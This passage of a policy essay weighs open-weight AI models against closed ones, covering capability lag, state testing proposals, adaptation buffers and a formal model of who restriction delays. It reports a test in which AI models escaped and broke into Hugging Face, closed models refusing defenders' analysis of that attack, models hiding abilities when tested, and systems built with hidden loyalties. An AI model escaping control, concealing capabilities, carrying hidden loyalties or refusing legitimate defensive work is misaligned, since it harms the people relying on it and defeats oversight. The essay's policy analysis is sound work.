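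Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems sold to the armed forces, and those systems might pass every security test and later obey the company's leaders. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive use of AI that is far better than people at cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

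Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, and the argument assumes AI more capable than today's in most respects. But the danger would exist even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked, so the argument applies to both company executives and elected leaders. Banning open models would not reduce this danger and could increase it.

Open models would help most against the third route, because access is no longer exclusive once outsiders have something comparable. They would help less against hidden loyalties, because a military system can stay secret no matter how many other models are public. They would do almost nothing about an army of obedient machines, though citizens with good AI on their laptops might learn about the plot sooner.

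### What a trailing model is good enough for

The lag matters more when a task involves an opponent than when it has a fixed standard. If a model summarises medical notes well enough today, it will still do so next year, however far the frontier has advanced. But a model that has to beat another model may become useless as soon as the other one improves.

An old model protects the privacy of a conversation as well as a new one does if users run it on their own computers. In January 2026 an American judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council notes that OpenAI could produce them because they were on its servers, whereas a company that ran its own model would have kept the records itself. Manufacturers planned to sell laptops from autumn 2026 that run models of roughly 120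 billion weights without an internet connection. But Kimi K3 is more than twenty times that size, so what one person can run at home is further from the frontier than the best open model is.

Open models can handle most everyday work. Mozilla found that they now match closed models in coding, following instructions and general knowledge. They trail on long jobs with many steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests such jobs, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model scored 67.9 per cent. A small firm can accept that gap and check the results more carefully.

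Cyber defence includes tasks of both kinds. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. The staff then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to an Nvidia account cited by Daily Sabah. A weaker model was enough to analyse an attack after it happened, but it might not have been able to keep the attacker out. A defender who wants to find flaws before an attacker does needs a model about as good as the attacker's, or a good head start.

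In military competition the opponent matters even more. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. If he is right, publishing or withholding open models would do little about that danger. A rival state that relied on open weights would always trail the frontier, and it would still need its own chips, drones and military data.

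The two claims made for trailing open models are therefore difficult to combine. If a lead of some months is enough for defenders to beat criminals, it should also be enough for a company or president with frontier models to beat the public. If that lead isn't enough, perhaps because defence is much easier than attack, the public may be able to resist, but then the lag isn't what makes open models safe.

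A public resisting a coup is much larger than a criminal gang, since it includes courts, companies, local governments and most of the army. Their combined size would partly make up for having slightly older AI, and together they might be stronger than a few conspirators with the newest. Much would depend on who had the computers, because the conspirators could own far more than anyone else.

The lead in such a case would also be longer than the published lag, because a developer can use a closed model privately before releasing it. If open models were six months behind the released frontier and a company had been using its next model privately for four months, outsiders would be ten months behind the company. If that model was speeding up the company's research, a ten-month lead could represent much more progress than it does today.

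Letting open models trail by different amounts in different fields could reduce the conflict. Developers could remove dangerous biology from an open model's training data while keeping the model close to the frontier in law, accounting or detecting propaganda, where a watchdog needs help and a terrorist gains little. This wouldn't work well for cyber capability, because an AI that is good at finding and repairing flaws in code can also find them for an attacker.

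Davidson and his colleagues recommend a different counterweight. They want AI developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, enforce rules against misuse and let auditors look for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy critical AI from more than one provider. A legislature or court with access to the strongest systems would have no lag, and nobody would have to publish the weights. But the access would last only as long as the developer honoured it or someone could enforce it, and both are least certain during an attempt to seize power. A newspaper or opposition party with its own open model could at least keep using that model after the developer cut off access to the stronger ones.

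## The case for state oversight of capable open models

People who want the state to oversee open models can accept that openness lowers prices and disperses power. They object to treating a model as safe just because better ones exist. Whether a model can help someone attack a power grid depends on what the model can do and how well operators have protected the grid, which are the same whether or not a stronger model exists.

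### Danger depends on capability, not rank

Suppose that AI can guide an untrained person through a serious cyberattack once it reaches a certain level of capability. If a closed model reaches that level in January and open models trail by six months, an open model will reach it in July, and nobody will be able to monitor its use or withdraw it. Closed models will be more capable by then, but a criminal could still use the open model for the attack.

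Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some future models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially", though they did not claim this of any model that existed then. They expected that such a model might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. They too wanted a delay before open release, but one that depended on the state of those defences, whereas the present lag depends on how quickly open developers catch up.

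An open model may also become dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open model by the most a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning. Suppose closed models gain 10 points a year on some capability scale and open models trail by 5 points, or six months. If a well-guarded closed model becomes dangerous at 100 points and an open model at 95, both become dangerous on the same day. Defenders would still have had six months to use 95-point closed models, but a government that waited for a closed model to prove dangerous before examining open ones would get no warning.

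Open models can also trail the frontier by much less in a dangerous field than they do on average. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. But before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as it could make it, and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to Bengio and colleagues. A model's distance from the frontier therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe to release.

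The main difficulty with the argument is that how capable a model must be to be dangerous can change. If software companies repair flaws faster than open models improve, a model that would have been dangerous in January may do little damage in July. The case for relying on the lag depends on this, which is more plausible for software than for biology, where Amodei expects attackers to keep a strong advantage. Supporters of oversight need only show that somebody should check before an irreversible release, even if defences sometimes keep up.

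*Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a capability threshold as a coherent trigger for control but an incomplete rule, because equally capable models can deserve different treatment if, for example, attackers already have a substitute for one but not the other.

### Why developers may release too much

A company that publishes a model may gain reputation, attract engineers or sell more cloud computing. If a stranger uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers currently "only internalise some" of the potential cost of the risks, meaning they would pay for only part of the damage.

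Suppose a release would earn its developer $50 million and be worth $100 million to users, but has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the release would leave society as a whole $50 million worse off on average. The developer would still gain $50 million unless someone made it pay for the damage.

The developer of a harmless model faces the opposite problem. It doesn't collect most of the value users get, so it may keep the model private even when everyone would be better off having it. Externalities therefore justify having someone other than the developer find out what a particular model can do, but not restricting open models in general.

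The risk grows with the number of developers, because a dangerous model spreads if even one of them misjudges it and publishes it. If ten developers each had such a model, and each had a 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger and holding back, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 65 per cent. This assumes that they judge independently, but shared evidence would make their mistakes more alike.

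Making developers pay for damage would improve their incentives, but Seger and colleagues saw two problems with relying on lawsuits. It is hard to prove that a release caused an attack when a criminal chose to carry it out, and a court can act only afterwards. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds no precedent on whether such a release would be negligent. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2024 that open developers may find it impossible to meet duties covering what other people do with their models. A test before release avoids this problem because the developer answers only for the model it is about to publish.

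Some companies are building tests without being required to. In December 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Free tools should help small developers who want to be careful, but a developer who dislikes the result can still publish the model. Seger and colleagues also worried that developers would choose friendly assessors if allowed to pick their own.

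Seger and colleagues also questioned whether open release is as democratic as its supporters believe. It lets many more people use and develop AI, but a private company still decides on everyone's behalf whether to publish a model that nobody can later withdraw. They thought the public should have more influence over that decision, for example through citizens' assemblies or regulation by elected governments.

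### Amodei's statement of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to American frontier performance at a much lower price, and some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Because Anthropic had not signed the industry letter, critics accused it of wanting to protect its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and described the dangers that worried him more.

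He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government does not need to publish its models, and banning American companies from using Chinese models would not weaken its army.

Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may pursue aims their makers did not intend. He does think open weights may carry a higher risk here, but a ban on business use would not reduce it, because criminals would ignore it. He concedes that such a ban would shield American AI companies, including his own, from competition.

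His three proposals match these fears. The first is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which can't make enough of its own, and to stop smuggling. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which helps Chinese developers get round that shortage. Since Chinese companies make the strongest open models, both measures would probably lengthen the lag as well. Anyone who relies on the lag for safety therefore has a reason to support them, even without sharing Amodei's view of China.

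The third proposal would require every sufficiently capable model to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and he accepts that new training methods may make them safer. He would test closed models too, which seems right because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that same month were closed.

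His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had described the powers he wanted, based on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A government agency or an authorised private body would test frontier models, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The comparison works better for closed models than for open ones. An aviation regulator that discovers a fault can ground every aircraft of that type, and a company can withdraw a closed model, but the government can block open weights only before their release.

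Anthropic published detailed proposals with the essay. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer only if it met both of these conditions:

- it trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These limits spare start-ups and universities, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument that oversight should depend on a model's capability. A company with modest revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt however dangerous its model was, and distillation makes such a model cheaper to build. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. But applying that threshold would require at least a basic test of small developers'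 models.

The timing also suits closed models better. Developers would publish test results when they deploy a significantly more capable model, but the independent evaluator would review a risk report issued every six months. A company can still fix a problem that the review finds in a closed model, but an open model would need independent review before release, as Amodei's July statement implies.

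### Who gains from the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, and in July both were warning officials in Washington about powerful open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observed that such companies stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls this regulatory capture, meaning established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI answered that it supports open models within a national framework, though it had not explained how that would work.

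The argument continued in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). After an investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He pointed to exemptions for smaller developers. Sacks then compared a testing agency to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he did not expect to adopt the same rules.

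The exemptions partly address the charge of regulatory capture. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict regulation, although he admits that large chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison favours his argument, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and a city can support thousands of restaurants. Mishcon de Reya likewise thinks a rich laboratory can absorb the costs of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It considers capability thresholds with exemptions the right structure, but thinks AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

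Even a test that applied to everyone could favour closed models. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would assess whether a model, as deployed with its safeguards, poses a significant risk. A closed model could pass because its filters work, while an equally capable open model failed because users could remove its safeguards. If the difference in risk is real, it is a reason to treat the two differently. But closed developers would benefit commercially from that treatment, so they would have an interest in overstating how well their filters work.

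The other side has commercial interests too. Chip sellers and cloud companies backed the July letter, and in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Anthropic and OpenAI have also not always wanted the same rules. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Axios reported that OpenAI later backed a version without those requirements.

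An argument can be true even if the company making it profits from it. Anyone can check the reasoning about thresholds and externalities without trusting Anthropic, and Seger and colleagues made much of the same argument in 2023 while warning that companies might use safety as an excuse to hurt competitors. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word, for instance about what its unreleased models can do. That is a good reason to keep AI companies from choosing the tests or the testers, but it doesn't justify going without tests.

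### Acting on a failed test

Testing protects people only if someone can stop a model that fails. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary testing and states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. By August, the White House was reportedly preparing to include open-weight models in the voluntary scheme (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, 2026). Developers could still decline to take part. In November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for the government to have authority to halt the most dangerous models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

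A bill introduced that month, the American AI Security Act, would create something close to that authority. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This limits the queues that Sacks fears, and the NSA could finish examining a closed model after its release. But an open model could be released permanently before anyone had finished testing it.

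The tests are also immature. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a similar proposal from OpenAI and found that policymakers would still have to build most of the measurement methods, thresholds and testing bodies it relied on.

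Foreign developers are the hardest case. If a Chinese company publishes a model that would fail an American test, the US government can forbid American businesses to use it, but that would not stop criminals, as Amodei explained. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an attack. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But a labelling rule burdens a company far less than a ban on publishing its best model, so those rules are weak evidence that China would block a release.

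Without such an agreement, American testing would bind American developers but not cover the strongest open models, which are Chinese. That could hurt defenders who need an open model by leaving them with only foreign ones. Mishcon de Reya concludes that keeping weights closed may delay the spread of capability but won't change the long-term outcome, because capability spreads anyway and determined states get what they want. Supporters of oversight can accept much of this, since a delay would give defenders time they need.

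Tests would also be useful even when nobody can block a release. If testers found a dangerous capability in a closed frontier model, software companies and hospitals would learn what an open model might be able to do some months later. American testers could download a Chinese model on the day it came out and warn the people most exposed to it, though by then attackers could have downloaded it too.

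## The case for using the delay to prepare, and a model of who is delayed

Warning people about what open models will soon be able to do helps only if they act on the warning. Several researchers hold a middle position based on this. They think dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do, and that trying to prevent this permanently would be oppressive and would fail. But they also think society isn't ready, so they want the state to use the months before open models catch up to make attacks harder and less damaging.

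### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls those months an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She means a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and still have time to prepare. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, that some of them will try, and that nobody can yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such AI from them indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

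Toner's reason is that a government can target either the frontier or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid. The frontier at any time consists of a few systems that need enormous computing clusters, so officials know where to look. Reproducing a fixed capability, however, gets cheaper every year. According to Toner, a gaming chip in a laptop can often do a task that needed a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier. Misuse by terrorists depends on fixed capabilities, so anyone trying to prevent it by controlling access would have to watch more people each year.

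She compares this with an imaginary world where making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons still need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, controlling them has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

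Toner is equally critical of advocates of open AI who think the argument can end there. If nobody can stop dangerous AI from spreading, people need some other protection from it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the abilities of frontier models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field. Many of these measures don't involve AI, so they don't depend on defenders having the better model.

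A government can make the buffer end later by encouraging developers to delay open equivalents of a dangerous model, or start earlier by supporting research that shows sooner which capabilities are coming. An early forecast could make the buffer longer than the lag between closed and open models, because a hospital can stockpile masks before any model has the dangerous capability. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

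Her position therefore allows some restriction. She approves of the current practice, where companies keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation would be content with a delay of a year or two. Someone who wants a short review before each powerful release doesn't disagree with her much.

She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive together, or infrastructure operators might take too long to change their practices. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. She also doubts that adaptation will protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

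### Why the largest developers usually get there first

A buffer exists only if somebody discovers a dangerous capability before attackers have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the developers who spend most on computing will usually discover such capabilities first. They start from the observation that training to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a common test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

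Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)), where i is the money spent, f<sub>h</sub> gives the amount of computing that money buys, and f<sub>a</sub> gives the performance developers can get from that computing. Better chips improve f<sub>h</sub>, and better training methods improve f<sub>a</sub>. Over time, smaller developers can therefore afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements let a large developer get better performance for the same spending, which they call the performance effect.

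Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the price halves every year. A company with $100 million can have it now, and one with $25 million can have it in two years. But by then the first company's $100 million will buy training that would cost $400 million today, so it stays ahead and may have found something new.

In practice the largest developers have also raised their spending faster than everyone else and kept their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. The gap can narrow when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a leader at that level has little room to improve, so others can catch up. Even then, the leader might have an advantage because it could afford to run many more copies of its model.

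The argument is about developers who train their own models, so it doesn't show that open models must trail closed ones. Open models trail at present because frontier developers have mostly chosen to keep their best models closed. Pilz and colleagues note that if one of these developers published its leading model, the capability would spread immediately and irreversibly. Theft would have much the same effect, but only for whoever got the file.

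Biology may also be an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3 did in the same year. A small group could build a similarly specialised biological tool before any large developer had seen the danger, in which case nobody would get a warning.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious or irresponsible people gain access to it. They want governments to require large developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find. But they don't think defence will always work. For example, a very good protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. For capabilities that strongly favour attackers, they want governments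 to prepare to restrict access. They are more willing than Toner to do this when adaptation looks hopeless.

### What adaptation includes

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of how governments could use the delay. It divides measures into two groups. The first group, which includes testing rules and safeguards, changes which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. The second, adaptation, takes the capabilities and their users as given and reduces the resulting harm.

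They trace harm through five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation works on the last three. Suppose that a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its files:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and the state could make punishment more likely.
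- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after the criminal gets in. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer wouldn't know which designs to trust.

This is a wider programme than Buterin's, since it includes punishment beforehand and repair afterwards. It can also restrict people's freedom. Bernardi and colleagues' examples include requiring social media users to prove that they are human and limiting the use of AI for important decisions. A state could therefore intervene heavily in how people live with AI without restricting any models.

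The historical examples are mixed. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths partly through speed limits and road safety campaigns, and more cautious pedestrians alone would have achieved less. But countries took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. Software companies can act much faster than that, though a water utility with old equipment may not.

Bernardi and colleagues care about how quickly a society can adapt as well as which defences it has. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. If a country needs two years to complete a cycle and new dangerous capabilities arrive every six months, unfinished defences will pile up, even if each would have been adequate if finished on time.

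They worried that readers would treat adaptation as a reason to abandon controls on AI, and wrote that better defences shouldn't give developers "free reign" to take risks. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel likewise want resilience together with stronger safeguards and shared standards for release. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is closer to Toner's idea. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (July 2026) describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems.

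### Why defence may need public action

Someone who thinks the state should leave models alone can still want it to pay for defence, mainly because many defences benefit people who don't pay for them, as Buterin also recognises. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same free software, and checking it thoroughly with a frontier model and repairing it would cost $1 million. If each organisation would avoid $1,000 of expected damage, the work is worth $10 million in total. But no single organisation would pay $1 million to save itself $1,000, and each would prefer somebody else to pay for the work.

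A system that detects an epidemic early has the same problem. Vaccination and air filtration protect the person who pays for them, but some of the protection goes to others, so people will usually buy too little of them as well.

A second reason is that those most at risk may not be able to pay for defences. According to the *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, mid-sized businesses often lack the money and expertise to adopt AI-powered defences. This makes them attractive targets for automated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A closed model that could find their weaknesses might be on sale for months before such a business hired anyone to use it. An attack would also harm others if, for example, the business supplied a hospital.

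CFG proposes sharing the cost of defensive AI with small firms, subsidising training, and giving operators of critical infrastructure cheaper access to approved tools. It would also require those operators to assess their security against AI, and would make strong defences a condition of some government contracts. It criticises existing European funding for putting large sums into computing and model training but comparatively little into resilience.

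Private companies will do some of the work without being asked. The seller of a widely used operating system has a reputation to protect and can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Security firms and insurers also have reasons to help. Gaps are more likely in free software with a few unpaid maintainers, in equipment its manufacturer no longer supports, and among customers too poor to interest a security firm.

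Large AI developers may not fill these gaps either, and Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to hire them to do so. Some defences also need permission as well as money. An AI that protects a power company might need access to sensitive networks and authority to act before a human can approve, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. A company that sells the AI is badly placed to decide whether such access and authority are acceptable.

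The United States has already paid for some preparation of this kind without having to restrict a model. Bernardi and colleagues cite investments by DARPA, its military research agency, and ARPA-H, its health counterpart, in protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws became widely available.

### Whom does restriction delay?

Everyone in the middle position assumes that keeping a capability closed for a while holds back attackers more than defenders. Daniel Commey examines this assumption in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (July 2026). He imagines a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and compares four things it could do:

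- under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the weights and decides who may use the model;
- with a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the laboratory publishes the weights later;
- it can publish the weights immediately with safeguards, which users can remove;
- it can publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

Three groups respond to these policies. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for a substitute if the laboratory refuses to serve them. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries usually attack only when a suitable model is easy to get. Distributed defenders, the many software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, may also have to look for a substitute.

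Nobody knows in advance how long a search will take, so Commey treats the time as random. He gives sophisticated adversaries a rate λ<sub>S</sub> and defenders a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. A rate of 1 means an average wait of one year, and a rate of 2 means six months. The rates for separate routes add up. If stealing a model and distilling it would each take two years on average, each has a rate of 0.5, and an adversary trying both would wait one year on average. In his baseline case λ<sub>S</sub> is 0.95 and λ<sub>D</sub> is 0.70, so adversaries wait almost 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

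To rank the policies, Commey adds up the benefits to users, then subtracts the harm from attacks and the one-time loss from an irreversible release. Commey discounts future benefits and harms at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Harm from sophisticated adversaries grows with their capability and shrinks as defenders become more capable. Commey counts harm from opportunistic misuse separately, and it is highest when a model is public and has no safeguards.

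### When restriction helps the adversary

The first result compares how long each group has the capability while the laboratory restricts it. The discounted total for a group with rate λ is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more time than defenders exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. Commey calls this access inversion. His baseline rates give adversaries 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a difference of about two months.

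After one year of restriction in the baseline case, adversaries still have a 39 per cent chance of lacking a substitute for the model, and defenders a 50 per cent chance. If the model were equally useful to both, publishing it at the start would therefore have added more to the defenders' expected capability. But in one of Commey's examples, where defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders'.

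Access inversion doesn't prove that publication is better, because opportunistic adversaries could gain almost the whole capability from publication. It is also easy to misapply. The model assumes that defenders under controlled access can't use the capability until they find a substitute. That fits a laboratory that shares its model with a few dozen partners, but fits badly if any business can buy access on the first day. And if both groups get their substitute by downloading the same open model, they get it at the same time, so λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub> should be close.

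Still, defenders are sometimes the ones delayed, as Hugging Face's staff were in July when closed models refused to analyse the break-in. A provider that turns defenders away in an emergency delays the wrong people. Commey suggests that providers set up an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter. Important operators could also keep a self-hosted model ready, and they would not have to publish it.

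The second main result is a threshold for how fast adversaries must find substitutes (λ<sub>S</sub>) before publication beats control. Commey derives it from a simplified model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. If adversaries would never find a substitute, control often does better, because publication gives them something they could not otherwise get. As λ<sub>S</sub> rises, control prevents less of their activity and its advantage shrinks.

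Let θ be control's advantage in the starting case, divided by the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. The two policies tie when λ<sub>S</sub> equals ρ × θ/(1 − θ). With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.75, the threshold is 1.05, which corresponds to an average wait of a little over eleven months. Publication is better only if adversaries would, on average, find a substitute sooner than that. If θ is 0.9, the threshold wait falls to just under four months.

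A threshold doesn't always exist. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are too large. If θ is 0 or less, the other benefits of publication justify it even if adversaries would never otherwise get the capability. The threshold can therefore support either side, and people who agree on how fast adversaries find substitutes may still disagree about θ.

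### What a head start is worth

Getting a model early protects nobody until defenders have used it to put a protection in place. Under the defender-first policy, they must finish before the weights become public and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. Commey gives the chance of this as:

P = μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

Here μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries find a substitute if both had unlimited time. The second part reduces that chance because the head start ends after τ years.

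Commey's baseline μ of 2.5 means that deployment takes about five months on average. The table applies his formula to two deployment speeds, with λ<sub>S</sub> set to 0.95. Four months is the average lag in general capability that Epoch AI has measured since January 2026. According to Commey, seven months is the upper end of the lag in cyber capability that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026. The results are new calculations from illustrative inputs that Commey did not estimate from data, so they are not forecasts.

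| Average time to deploy | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five months (μ = 2.5) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Two years (μ = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

A four-month head start gives the faster defender an even chance of being ready in time and the slower one about a one-in-eight chance. Even if the model stayed closed permanently, the slower defender would have only about a one-in-three chance, because adversaries would probably find a substitute first.

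Using the lag this way counts foreign open releases twice, because Commey's λ<sub>S</sub> already includes them. For this calculation, λ<sub>S</sub> should cover only other routes, such as theft, and might be lower. But even if it were zero, the faster defender's chance of success with four months would rise only from 0.50 to 0.57, because most failures come from defenders taking longer than the head start.

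Governments can raise the deployment speed, μ, by paying for repairs and helping people install them, lower λ<sub>S</sub> by making theft and distillation harder, or lengthen the head start, τ, by delaying publication. In the formula, doubling the deployment speed always helps more than doubling the head start, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes during the extra time. For the slower defender with four months, doubling the speed raises the chance from 0.13 to 0.25, while doubling the head start raises it to 0.21. This favours spending on defence over delaying releases if the costs are similar, but nobody has shown that they are.

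The formula probably overstates how much short head starts help. It assumes that a defender has the same chance of finishing on any day, including the first. But repairs take some minimum time, since engineers must test them before installing them on hospital equipment. If every defender needed exactly five months, a four-month head start would protect none of them. The formula also covers only one representative deployment. If half of all hospitals finish in time, attackers can still choose targets among the other half.

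### Which policy wins

In Commey's baseline case, the defender-first policy narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access is well behind both, and minimally restricted publication comes last. The best window is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, so he warns against reading the length as a recommendation. A window that long would also be hard to achieve, because if another developer publishes an equally capable model after four months, holding back the laboratory's own model for the remaining sixteen or so months protects much less.

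Since the inputs are uncertain, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 different combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted publication in 6.8 per cent. So in more than four-fifths of the combinations, the best policy led to public weights, though often after a delay.

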